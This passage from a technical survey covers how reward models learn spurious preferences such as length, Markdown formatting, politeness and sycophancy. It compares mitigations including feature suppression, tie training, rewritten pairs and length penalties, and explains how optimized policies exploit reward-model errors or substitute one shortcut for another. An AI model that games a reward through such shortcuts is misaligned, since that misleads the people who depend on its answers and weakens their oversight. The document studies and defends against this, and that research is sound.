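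Wu and Choudhury also tested DIAL on training data with a deliberate shortcut. The task was to pick the odd one out of five foods, four of which belonged to the same category. A model trained only on sets with four fruits can learn to choose whatever is not fruit, and such models did about as well as guessing on other categories. DIAL learned the general rule of picking the odd one out when it also had unlabelled examples from those categories.

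Matching representations across domains can only remove what differs between them. If longer responses are equally common in both, it does nothing to stop the model from rewarding length. If the target responses differ because they are better, matching will also push the model to erase that difference. Wu and Choudhury point out that the representations can match even when the model learns the wrong rule. For example, if the source sets are mostly fruit with one vegetable and the target sets are the reverse, the model could represent fruit in one domain like vegetables in the other.

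### Suppressing style features

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) edits the internal activations of a finished reward model without training it further. It uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. These autoencoders have 131,072 features per layer, with about 34 to 50 active in the edited layers. Other researchers had already trained them on the Llama model from which the reward models were built.

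To find the features that respond to formatting, Sun and colleagues had a language model write 500 answers in Markdown and then remove the formatting without changing the words. For each feature, they measured how much more active it was with formatting and how much this difference varied between answers. They selected the ten features with the largest and most consistent differences. Whenever the reward model scores a response, the method sets these features to zero and passes the reconstructed activations to the next layer.

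This procedure requires no preference labels, but the developer must name the feature and produce pairs that differ only in that feature. It matches the invariance assumption more closely than a correlation penalty does. If better answers happen to have more formatting, that correlation does not affect which features are chosen.

The table shows results on RM-Bench, averaged over six reward models. In the alternative method, Sun and colleagues directly subtracted the average difference between the formatted and plain activations.

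| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| SteerRM | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
| Direct subtraction | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |

SteerRM gained 7.3 points on Hard but lost 5.1 on Easy and 1.0 on Normal. As with Wang and colleagues' patterning, most of this change seems to come from removing a style bonus rather than from recognizing errors better. Accuracy on Easy and Hard still differs by about 30 points. Length probably explains part of that gap, because RM-Bench also varies length and the chosen features concern only Markdown.

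Sun and colleagues conclude that sparse features are necessary because direct subtraction failed. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because they subtracted the same vector from every response, formatted or not. Just before a linear last layer, this would leave every reward margin unchanged. In earlier layers it has an effect only because later layers are nonlinear, and it can give plain responses activations unlike any the model produced in training. A fairer test would have removed each response's component along the formatting direction, as Fein and colleagues did in the final layer.

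Formatting features can also carry useful information. When Sun and colleagues took features they had found in the Skywork model and suppressed them in the Tulu reward model, accuracy on the Hard subset rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but accuracy on Easy fell from 91.9% to 54.2%. Accuracy on Normal, where style gives neither response an advantage, also fell, from 73.8% to 63.4%. The researchers suggest that Tulu uses the same features to judge clarity and structure. Suppressing features chosen for Tulu did much less harm and left Normal accuracy almost unchanged at 73.6%, so developers should repeat the search for each reward model.

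The method also worked for politeness in a small test. Adding phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers in 200 mathematics and code pairs lowered Skywork's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0%, a gain of ten pairs. Flattery and agreement may be harder to remove. The formatting features were mostly in the first few layers, and beyond the tenth layer the autoencoders no longer reproduced the reward model's activations well. Recognizing that a response endorses a user's false belief requires understanding both texts, which probably happens in later layers. Suppressing features for such agreement there would probably require autoencoders trained on the reward model itself.

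## Pairs of equal quality and rewritten pairs

A developer can change the training pairs, rather than the reward model itself, so that the spurious feature no longer predicts the winner. In classification, this is called counterfactual augmentation. The developer changes one thing about an example and adds the new version with whatever label now fits. In Waterbirds, for example, the developer could paste the same gull onto a forest and keep the label "waterbird". In 2019, Kaushik and colleagues applied the idea to text by having people edit film reviews to flip the sentiment while changing as little else as possible. A classifier then cannot use the words that appear in both versions to tell them apart.

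With comparisons, a developer can also pad an answer with empty sentences and label the padded and original versions as equally good. A class label can't express this, because it describes a single image rather than how two outputs should relate. The ordinary preference loss can handle the tie if the developer enters it twice, with each response as the winner once, or enters it once and picks the winner by coin flip.

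### Why random labels shrink a shortcut

Coin-flip labels seem to carry no information, but they do affect training, because the loss penalizes a confident mistake more than it rewards a confident success. Suppose a reward model scores the padded answer above the original by a margin of 2. If the coin picks the padded answer, the gradient raises the margin with a strength of 0.12. If it picks the original, the gradient lowers the margin with a strength of 0.88. The average push is therefore 0.38 downward. Averaged over both labels, the loss for a tie with margin *m* is

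tie loss = −½ log σ(*m*) − ½ log σ(−*m*)

This function is convex and symmetric, with its minimum at *m* = 0. Its slope is ½ tanh(*m*/2), so training on ties always pushes the margin toward zero, whether the model favors padding or penalizes it. All margins are zero at the start of training, so ties have no effect until the model begins to rely on something that differs between the tied responses.

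Moya and colleagues call the method tie training. Their theory assumes that the two responses in a tie have identical core features and different spurious ones. Random labels then make the average winner-minus-loser difference zero, so ties contribute nothing to μ. They add only to the spurious entries of Σ. If ordinary pairs make up a share α of the data and ties the rest, the weights settle where

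( Σ + ((1 − α)/α) Σ_tie ) *w* = (2/β) μ

In the two-feature example, suppose the ties add 1 to the spurious variance. This would happen if 20% of the data were ties whose responses differed on the spurious feature by twice the typical amount. The table shows the three earlier cases with these ties added, again with β = 1 and a correlation of 0.8.

| Mean difference (core, spurious) | Weights without ties | Weights with ties |
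|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.4) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.56, 0.56) | (0.88, 0.15) |
| (0.5, 0) | (2.78, −2.22) | (1.47, −0.59) |

In the middle row, the spurious weight falls by almost three quarters. The core weight rises because the model no longer splits the credit for wins between quality and length.

In the top row, annotators judge only by quality, and better answers happen to be longer. Ties change nothing there, because two equally good responses have equal chances of winning, so the coin flips agree with the correct model. Balancing the groups or training against a length expert would have created a length penalty here. The bottom row shows that ties also shrink a length penalty, so they could help with the overcorrected reward models that Fein and colleagues found.

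Ties do lower accuracy on familiar data when the spurious feature carries information about quality that the model cannot get elsewhere. In the earlier version of the middle row with unmodelled quality, each feature correlates with true quality at 0.89. The model's score correlates with true quality at 0.94 without ties and 0.92 with them. If the link between length and quality then reverses in new data, the score's correlation drops to 0 without ties but only to 0.85 with them.

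Ties that vary only one spurious feature can increase the weight on another. Suppose the two features in the same calculation are length and lists, both spurious, and the ties vary only length. Lists then take the place of the core feature, and their weight rises from 0.56 to 0.88. Moya and colleagues prove that, under a regularity condition, ties reduce the overall size of the spurious contribution, but an individual spurious weight can still grow. Ties should therefore vary in as many spurious features as possible.

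### Experiments with ties

If the spurious features vary equally in all directions, the theory gives a simple upper bound on the fraction of the spurious weight that remains:

α λ₀ / ( α λ₀ + (1 − α) σ² )

Here λ₀ is the spurious variance in ordinary pairs and σ² the variance in ties. If 30% of pairs are ties and σ² is five times λ₀, at most 32% of the spurious weight remains. Linear simulations by Moya and colleagues closely followed this formula. The spurious weights still fell sharply when they used near-ties, whose responses differed slightly in core features. However, the random labels of near-ties also push the core weight toward zero. If the ties in the middle row of the table also added 0.1 to the core variance, the core weight would be 0.77 instead of 0.88, and the spurious weight 0.19 instead of 0.15.

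The neural-network experiment described earlier also tested the method where the linear theory does not apply. Each tie paired a response with a version that had the same core features but all its spurious features reversed. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy under a reversed correlation rose from about 25% to about 70%, and accuracy on ordinary test pairs hardly changed. The benefit appeared only with larger training sets, because with few pairs most errors came from imprecise estimates rather than the shortcut. Even with ties, the network was about 45 points more accurate when the spurious feature agreed with quality than when it conflicted, compared with a gap of 70 points without ties.

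In the hotel task, Moya and colleagues added ties to the 5,000 ordinary pairs until ties made up 30% of the total. The two hotels in a tie had nearly equal value by the formula that defined quality. In an informative tie, one hotel, chosen at random, had the most impressive irrelevant attributes possible (a new building, a huge lobby), and the other had the least impressive. In an uninformative tie, the irrelevant attributes correlated with value as usual, so they differed little between the hotels. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on new pairs.

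| Training data | Usual correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With uninformative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

With informative ties, the model did better when the correlations were reversed than when they were absent. A small remaining shortcut would produce this result. When the irrelevant attributes are exactly reversed, they lower the better hotel's margin without changing its sign, as long as they have less weight than quality. Random attributes sometimes differ enough to outweigh a small difference in quality.

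The models with ties also trained on about 2,100 more pairs, and more training steps of any kind could weaken a shortcut left over from short training. That might explain part of the gain from uninformative ties, but not the 10-point advantage of informative ties on reversed pairs, because both sets were the same size. In a separate series with five runs per setting, the first 10% of ties raised accuracy on reversed pairs by 11.4 points, and accuracy reached 86.4% with 50% ties in the training set.

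### Choosing which ties to use

A tie has no effect if the model is already indifferent between its two options, so a developer with many candidate ties might need only a few. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, derive two rules for choosing them. Both rules start with a model trained only on the ordinary pairs. They measure how much this model relies on the shortcut by its "spurious energy", which is the average squared contribution of spurious features to the margin across the data.

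The influence rule estimates how much adding each tie would lower this energy. For *N* ordinary pairs, the influence of a tie with margin *m* is

(β/2N) · tanh(*m*/2) · alignment

The tanh factor measures how strongly a tie changes the model's weights. Alignment measures whether that change would reduce the energy once the ordinary pairs have moved the weights back toward their old values. Alignment can have the wrong sign, so some ties increase reliance on the shortcut. Choosing the ties with the highest influence is optimal as long as their total weight is small. Calculating influence requires each tie's gradient and an estimate of the loss's curvature.

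The margin rule picks the ties with the largest absolute margins, which requires only scoring the responses. If the spurious differences are normally distributed with the same pattern of variation as in the ordinary data, a tie's expected influence is proportional to *m* tanh(*m*/2), where *m* is its margin. A tie with a margin of 2 then has about 76 times the expected influence of one with a margin of 0.2.

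In a linear model, the predicted influence had the right sign for 99.8% of ties, and 100 ties chosen by margin worked as well as about 300 random ones. The language-model experiments used a new version of the hotel task and a task with emojis. In the emoji task, the safe response was always preferred and usually contained more blue diamonds than the unsafe one. Each tie paired a safe response with a copy of it without diamonds. The table shows accuracy after the correlation reversed.

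| Task | 500 random ties | 500 ties chosen by margin | Chosen ties needed to beat 750 random ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% | 300 |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% | 500 |

The savings are therefore 60% of the ties on hotels and a third of those on emojis. The influence rule did about as well as the margin rule on hotels and worse on emojis, so its extra computation brought no clear benefit. In a single run with the larger Qwen3-4B model, both rules also did better than random choice.

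These figures include only the ties used in the final training run. Before that run, the developer must train a model on all 5,000 ordinary pairs, create 2,000 candidate ties and score them. Training on the whole pool would have taken less work overall, and it also gave the highest accuracy on hotels, 95.3%. Selection is useful when a biased model already exists, or when people have to check that each chosen pair is a tie.

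Training a new model with ties works much better than continuing to train that biased model. On hotels, continued training with all 2,000 ties reached 80.2% on reversed pairs and did not reduce the model's sensitivity to the irrelevant fields. A model trained from the start with the same ties reached 95.3%, and its sensitivity was 98% lower.

The margin rule could also pick the wrong pairs from natural data. In these experiments, every tie was exact because the program had changed only the irrelevant fields or removed the emojis. A pool assembled by people or a language model would include pairs in which one response is clearly better. A good reward model gives such pairs large margins, so the rule would pick them early, and their random labels would train the model to ignore a real difference in quality.

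### Reusing responses from other prompts

All the ties so far depended on knowing the spurious features or having a formula for quality. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) needs neither, because it pairs prompts with responses to other prompts. It combines each preference pair with two others chosen at random, which gives two responses to the first prompt and four to other prompts. From these it builds 14 new comparisons for the first prompt. In eight, a response to that prompt beats a response to another prompt, even if it lost its original comparison. The other six compare two responses to other prompts and count as ties.

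The on-topic and off-topic responses come from the same collection, so winners in the eight decided comparisons are not longer than losers on average. They are also no more likely to have bold type, a stock opening phrase, or any other feature that doesn't depend on the prompt, even if nobody has identified that feature.

From 700,000 pairs, the method produced 9.8 million new comparisons, most of them very easy. Liu and colleagues scored a random half of these with an ordinary reward model and kept the ones where the model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The final training set had 2.4 million pairs, 3.4 times as many as the original.

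Liu and colleagues used a pairwise reward model, which takes both responses as input and predicts which is preferred. Its RewardBench accuracy rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. Accuracy improved by 14 points on difficult chat pairs and 5 on safety but fell by 4 on reasoning. They suggest that surface features already had less effect on mathematics and code. Another possible reason is that some qualities, such as the validity of a proof, don't depend on the prompt. If a valid and an invalid proof are both paired with a question about cooking, neither answers it, so the method labels them a tie. Training on such ties then discourages the model from relying on validity, much as it does with length.

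The ties seem to contribute little. Liu and colleagues also trained a reward model without them and compared the policies trained on the two models' labels. The length-adjusted win rates were 52.5% with ties and 51.7% without, compared with 33.5% for the ordinary reward model. On a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, the version without ties scored slightly higher. Most of the improvement therefore came from the comparisons between on-topic and off-topic responses. *Selective Tie Learning* points out that the theory of tie training does not cover these ties, because two responses to unrelated prompts also differ in core features.

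Swapping prompts also cannot remove a shortcut that depends on the prompt, such as agreeing with the user. When the new prompt is unrelated, neither response agrees or disagrees with it, so the tie gives no evidence about sycophancy.

### Rewriting responses

Language models can now make the careful edits that Kaushik and colleagues obtained from people. Bharadwaj and colleagues used such edits to reduce the five biases they had studied. They fine-tuned reward models on additional pairs in which the rejected response had an exaggerated amount of one feature, such as jargon or flattery. On average, the models' preferences then differed from people's on 32.5% of rewritten test pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same.

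Rewritten pairs require the developer to name each feature and pay for the rewrites. They also keep pushing the score in one direction: if the more heavily formatted response always loses, training keeps lowering the score for formatting, whereas a tie stops having an effect once the model scores both responses equally. This is reasonable for features people dislike but risky for lists, which people often want.

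*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) uses pairs with similar content but different lengths, and pairs with similar lengths but different content. *Selective Tie Learning* notes that this method, like RRM, keeps many added pairs even after filtering, so training requires more compute. REFORM rewrites responses to find a reward model's mistakes.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents CROME, a method that rewrites responses to vary the features that should matter. For each prompt, a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) lists the qualities that a good answer needs, such as accuracy or conciseness. It then makes the better answer worse in one of these qualities, or the worse answer better. CROME pairs each rewrite with its original and labels the version with more of the quality as preferred. With five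 qualities, one original pair gives ten rewrites.

Rewriting an answer to change one attribute usually also changes others. An answer revised for accuracy often becomes longer, for example, so training on these pairs could strengthen a length bias. CROME therefore also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. If the improved answer wins under its own question and ties under another, a general preference for length cannot explain both labels. As in RRM, CROME then keeps only the added pairs that an ordinary reward model got wrong or scored with low confidence.

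Srivastava and colleagues trained all three models in the table on the UltraFeedback preference data, so the RRM scores differ from those above. The third row includes only RewardBench pairs whose correct response was at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one. reWordBench alters the wording or layout of benchmark examples while mostly preserving their meaning.

| Test | Ordinary | RRM | CROME |
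|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, pairwise model | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| RewardBench, Bradley–Terry model | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Correct response much shorter, pairwise model | 63.5% | 67.7% | 83.2% |
| reWordBench, pairwise model | 60.0% | 64.7% | 73.1% |

The third row is the most direct evidence about length. The ordinary model and RRM did 15 to 18 points worse on these pairs than on RewardBench as a whole, while CROME did less than 5 points worse. The comparison is rough because the selected pairs may differ in subject and difficulty. However, with the Bradley–Terry loss, CROME scored 3 points below RRM on difficult chat pairs.

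Adding ties worked better than using the rewritten pairs alone. Ties between two answers placed under an unrelated question worked better than ties between an answer and its paraphrase, even though paraphrases are closer to what the theory of tie training assumes. A paraphrase usually keeps the length and layout of the original, so the two answers may differ too little in their spurious features.

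CROME's main drawback is that it needs calls to a language model to list the qualities and to produce every rewrite. It still outperformed RRM when Srivastava and colleagues gave RRM 25% or 50% more data to compensate. Replacing Gemini with the open model Gemma 3 27B lowered CROME's RewardBench score from 87.8% to 85.2%, still above RRM's. The trained reward models also scored 2 to 3 points higher than the language models that had written their data, so they were not just copying those models' judgements of what makes a good answer. But they could still inherit a bias in those judgements.

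### Who decides that two responses are equal

One objection to tie training is that it only repairs the dataset. A developer who can tell which responses are equally good already knows much of what the reward model was supposed to learn, and weakening a correlation by hand does not make training itself more robust. Moya and colleagues answer that the method leaves the loss unchanged, works with near-ties and does not require anyone to identify the spurious features. If the ties are varied enough, the responses will differ in many spurious features, including some that nobody has thought of.

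The last point is the strongest in theory and the least tested. Both papers on tie training used spurious features that the experimenters had chosen, and neither tested the method on natural preference data. Both describe building ties without knowing the spurious features in advance as an open problem.

A developer who can recognize near-ties could instead decide which response is slightly better and label it the winner. But length or confidence is most likely to sway a judge when the responses are close, so the winners would tend to have more of the spurious feature. Labeling near-ties by coin flip prevents this, and would also make use of pairs that developers often discard. The curators of the data that Liu and colleagues used had removed pairs with similar scores because their labels are more likely to be wrong.

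Random labels don't help, however, if the judgement of equality is biased. Suppose a judge values quality but also gives length *b* times as much weight as quality. When this judge calls two responses equal, the longer one is worse by *b* times the difference in length. Training then pushes the model to score them equally, which pulls the spurious weight toward *b* times the core weight rather than toward zero. The table repeats the two-feature calculation with such ties, which again add 1 to the spurious variance.

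| Judge's weight on length (*b*) | Annotators reward length: (0.56, 0.56) before ties | Annotators judge only quality: (1, 0) before ties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.88, 0.15) | (1, 0) |
| 0.5 | (0.71, 0.39) | (0.73, 0.29) |
| 1 | (0.56, 0.56) | (0.55, 0.45) |

If the judge has the same bias as the annotators, as in the bottom row, the ties leave the biased model unchanged. A judge with half their bias still improves it. But if the original labels were unbiased, a biased judge creates a new shortcut. Tie training thus moves a reward model toward the judge's standards. It makes sense when the judge can take more care than the original annotators, for example by checking facts or running code on a small number of pairs.

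A developer who creates a pair by padding an answer or removing its emojis does not need such a judge, because the developer knows that the edit changed nothing important. This works only for features that the developer can name and change without affecting the answer's quality. Flattery qualifies, because a developer can add praise to a correct answer without making it less correct. Endorsing a user's false belief, however, makes the answer wrong, so a response that endorses the belief is never equal in quality to one that corrects it. The developer then needs to know the right answer and label the correction as the winner.

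## What happens when a policy is optimized against the corrected reward

All the methods so far inherit from classification the assumption that a model's predictions do not affect which examples it will judge. This assumption fails for reward models because training moves the policy toward responses that score highly, including those that do so by mistake.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) describes a controlled experiment by Gao and colleagues that shows what typically happens. The policy's scores from the reward model used in training kept rising, but its scores from a stronger "gold" reward model, which stood in for true quality, rose at first and then fell.

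Even switching preference datasets can undo a gain. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained large reward models on labels from smaller ones. One large model beat its small teacher by 0.33 points on test pairs from the training dataset but trailed it by 2.61 points on another dataset about helpfulness. Policy training in effect selects responses that exploit the reward model's weaknesses, and the pairs in this test were not selected that way.

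### Identical rankings, different policies

Most reward-model benchmarks count how often the better response gets the higher score. The policy also depends on how much higher the score is, since the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(*r*/β).

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and β is 0.2. Reward models A and B rank the responses in the same order, and both wrongly put the long, empty one first.

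| Response | Starting probability | Score from A | Policy trained on A | Score from B | Policy trained on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and concise | 60% | 1.0 | 96.9% | 1.0 | 3.2% |
| Partly wrong | 39% | 0 | 0.4% | 0 | under 0.1% |
| Long and empty | 1% | 1.1 | 2.7% | 2.5 | 96.8% |

Ranking accuracy is the same for both models, but A's mistake does little harm and B's ruins the policy.

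Scaling every score by the same factor also leaves the rankings unchanged, but doubling all scores has the same effect on the policy as halving β. A bias correction can change the scale by accident. Subtracting the length term usually makes scores vary less, but it can make them vary more. *Reward Bias Substitution* gives an example in which length is negatively correlated with two other rewarded features, so the length term partly cancels them. Removing it raises the standard deviation of the scores from 1.12 to 1.41, and the policy then moves further on the remaining features, good and bad. Developers can check for this by comparing the spread of the scores before and after a correction.

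### What a correction can do to the policy

*Reward Bias Substitution* offers a framework for corrections that target one feature. It first approximates the reward as a weighted sum of measurable features φ_j, such as length, confidence and flattery:

*r* ≈ Σ *g*_j φ_j

The weights *g*_j are those that minimize the squared error on a fixed evaluation set. A single-feature mitigation is any change to the reward that brings one of these weights closer to zero. The standard example subtracts the feature's whole contribution:

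*r*′ = *r* − *g*_i φ_i

On the same evaluation set, the weight on feature *i* is now exactly zero and the other weights are unchanged, so a check for length bias on that set will pass by construction.

The weight may not be zero on other responses, because *g* depends on the data. In one of the paper's examples, the reward falls with length among short responses and rises with length among longer ones. If the evaluation set has responses of ordinary length, the fitted weight is 1.0, and subtracting it lowers the policy's true quality by 0.10. With the same reward model and starting policy but mostly short evaluation responses, the fitted weight is −1.4, so the correction adds a reward for length and quality rises by 0.14.

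Classifying a mitigation means comparing the best policy for *r* with the best policy for *r*′ at the same β, both on average true reward and on the average of every spurious feature other than the target. A feature is spurious if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other features are fixed. This definition resembles the invariance assumption, with true reward in place of people's choices.

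| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | success | success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | no effect | neutral substitution |
| Falls | overcorrection | harmful substitution |

### Why a fixed evaluation set is not enough

The central theorem in *Reward Bias Substitution* states that no score computed on a fixed evaluation set can always distinguish between success, substitution and overcorrection, even if it uses the true reward of every response. The proof constructs cases that look identical to the evaluator but have different outcomes.

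Each response in the construction has a length, a confidence and a quality. The true reward is quality alone. The learned reward is length + confidence + quality, and the mitigation removes length from it. On the evaluation set, the three features are independent and normally distributed. The cases differ only in how length correlates with confidence and quality under the starting policy.

If the features are normally distributed, optimization shifts each feature's average by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Removing length therefore changes average confidence by −corr(length, confidence)/β and average quality by −corr(length, quality)/β. The table shows the proof's four cases for β = 1. The third row uses 0.1, but the proof holds for any small positive number there. The last column is an additional calculation that scales the corrected reward so that both policies have the same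 KL divergence from the starting policy.

| Correlation of length with confidence, quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome | Change in quality at equal KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | success | +0.50 |
| 0.5, −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | success with a side effect | +0.72 |
| 0.5, 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | harmful substitution | +0.35 |
| 0, 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | overcorrection | −0.09 |

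"Substitution" here means any change in another spurious feature, so it includes the third row, where the policy becomes less confident rather than more.

The two failures also depend heavily on keeping β fixed. In the last three rows, removing length shrinks the reward's variation across the starting policy's responses, so the corrected policy stays closer to the starting policy. When the corrected and uncorrected policies are compared at equal KL divergence from the starting policy, the correction raises quality in the third row, and the loss in the fourth nearly disappears. Most of the harm in these examples therefore comes from weaker optimization, which a developer could offset by lowering β.

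The conclusion still holds without this effect. If length has a correlation of −0.3 with confidence and 0.5 with quality, the mitigation raises confidence by 0.60 and lowers quality by 0.20 at equal KL divergence. This is ordinary substitution, and the evaluation set looks the same as in the first row.

The theorem holds because the evaluator has no information about the starting policy. If the evaluation responses come from that policy and β is known, one can estimate what the optimized policy would do by weighting each response by e^(*r*/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when the optimized policy concentrates on responses that the starting policy rarely produces. The theorem also shows only that the problem can occur, not how common it is. But it seems to occur in practice. Benchmarks such as RewardBench and RM-Bench rate reward models without reference to any policy, and *Reward Bias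 Substitution* cites a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy.

A companion theorem gives a sufficient test for identifying the outcome, which is to sample from both optimized policies and measure the change in true reward and in each of the other spurious features. The test works almost by definition, but it is hard to apply because nobody can measure true reward directly and no list of spurious features is complete. It also compares averages, so it would miss a change that made half the responses longer and the other half shorter.

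Both results extend to DPO if its implicit reward replaces *r*, but the impossibility proof covers only corrections applied to a reward that has already been trained. A length term in the DPO loss, like the one Park and colleagues used, changes the training itself, so the proof does not cover it. One can still classify the term's effect by comparing the policies trained with and without it.

### A length penalty during training

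*Reward Bias Substitution* also reports full training runs of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using Group Relative Policy Optimization against a recent Skywork reward model. The runs subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with four random seeds for each of three values of λ.

| | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
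| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

An AUROC of 0.5 would mean that stated confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones no better than chance. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the damage.

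The paper classifies this as harmful substitution, with optimization pressure moving from length to confidence. But accuracy falls much more than confidence rises, and the experiment doesn't distinguish substitution from another possible cause. A policy under pressure to be brief may leave out the reasoning that helps it recall a fact, which would hurt free-form answers more than multiple-choice ones.

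It is also unclear whether the penalty corrected a bias, because its coefficient was fixed in advance and not estimated from the reward model. Fein and colleagues had found that some newer reward models favor short answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* attributes this to how their developers curated the data, citing the Skywork V2 series, which includes this reward model. If this model already favored short answers, the penalty made that bias worse.

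The result is also far from the optimum that the theory describes. Under the formula for the optimal policy, a penalty of 0.08 per token at the run's β of 0.02 would make a response about 55 times more likely for each token removed, other things being equal. Group Relative Policy Optimization normally rescales rewards within each group of responses, which weakens the effective penalty, and training stopped after 600 steps. The run is good evidence that a length penalty can harm a policy in ways that measuring length won't reveal, but it is weaker evidence for the theory's explanation of that harm.

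In the training run, the length penalty did not significantly change how often the policy gave in to the user. An increase might have been expected from 14,375 responses the researchers had collected from eight language models, all written to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behavior were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A correlation between two features shows where a policy could substitute one for the other under optimization, but it doesn't establish that the policy will do so.

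### Published corrections under best-of-N selection

The same researchers tested two existing length corrections, the local regression of Huang and colleagues and the linear probe of Fein and colleagues, on five reward models. They used best-of-N selection instead of training a policy. In this method, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model picks one.

On prompts from AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, the regression reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. That figure pools responses to different prompts, but selection happens among responses to the same prompt. Among those, the four newest reward models all had a negative correlation after the correction, and for three of them it was larger in size than before. On school mathematics problems, all five models had a positive correlation after the correction,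 and for the same four it was larger than before. ODIN's penalty has the same weakness.

The effects on quality were mixed. Length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval fell in two cases and rose in two others, and math accuracy fell by 3.6 points in one case. Two of these declines were larger than sampling noise would explain. The linear probe did better, improving quality for four of the five reward models.

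The researchers then reviewed 30 papers on mitigating bias in preference learning. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for Huang and colleagues and Fein and colleagues it fell only in the new tests. Another 12 reported an improvement after optimization but did not measure a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 did not measure the policy's quality, and none of the 30 measured its confidence. The review counts a method as a certified success only if no other listed feature changed. This is a strict standard, and the 12 positive results are still evidence that those methods helped overall.

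### The same problem in image classifiers

Image researchers had already seen models rely more on one shortcut as they relied less on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Neither matches in only 0.25% of the images.

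The table shows how many points of accuracy each method lost when one or both cues were misleading, compared with its accuracy on data like the training set.

| Method | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
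| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| JTT, first model trained for 1 pass | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, first model trained for 2 passes | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |

Group DRO with labels for one shortcut more than doubled the loss from the other. Refitting the last layer also increased that loss, but by less. JTT's results depended on how long the first model was trained. After one pass, that model mostly predicted the background, so its errors revealed the background shortcut. After two passes, it relied about equally on both cues, and upweighting its errors reduced reliance on the object but increased reliance on the background.

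Every method in the table still did better than ordinary training on the hardest images, where both cues were misleading, so the trade was worthwhile for those images. Group DRO reduced the model's reliance on both shortcuts when it had labels for both.

Li and colleagues also propose a method that needs only a list of the shortcuts and a way to alter each one in an image. It trains a separate last layer on each kind of altered image, and another classifier sets each layer's weight. The losses fell to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that a predictor unaffected by a complete set of such edits would depend only on core features, but that real sets cover only some of the shortcuts. The same limit applies to rewriting responses in preference pairs.

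These experiments support only part of the argument about reward models. In UrbanCars, retraining changed what the classifier relied on, and a fixed test set that varied both cues was enough to reveal the change. The same can happen when a developer retrains a reward model, as in the earlier calculation where ties that varied only length increased the weight on lists. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, by contrast, the reward's weight on confidence stays the same, and the change appears only in the policy.

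### Correcting several features and testing the policy

Developers can correct several features together. The group DRO results with both labels suggest that this works for features the developer can name, but the policy could still shift to a feature that nobody measured. Correcting several correlated features can also remove more of the information about quality that they share, as with bias experts trained separately on length and lists.

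Testing the policy itself addresses the problem more directly. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends optimizing against the corrected reward from at least two different starting policies, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy along with quality. Best-of-N selection takes less compute than reinforcement learning, but it also changes the policy less. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 3.2 nats for N = 64, and it can only pick from responses that the starting policy already writes. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further and may find errors that selection misses.

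The paper also suggests applying only a fraction of the correction. If some fraction improves quality, the full correction was too strong, and if none does, the correction probably removed useful information. But in the overcorrection example above, every fraction lowers quality at fixed β even though length is spurious. Most of that loss comes from weaker optimization, so developers should also compare policies at equal KL divergence.

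Evaluating a policy optimized against the corrected reward requires a measure of quality that does not share the reward model's biases. A language-model judge that gives confident answers higher scores would rate an overconfident policy as an improvement. Tasks with known answers, such as TriviaQA, avoid this problem, but they cover only part of what people want from a response.

### Robustness during policy training

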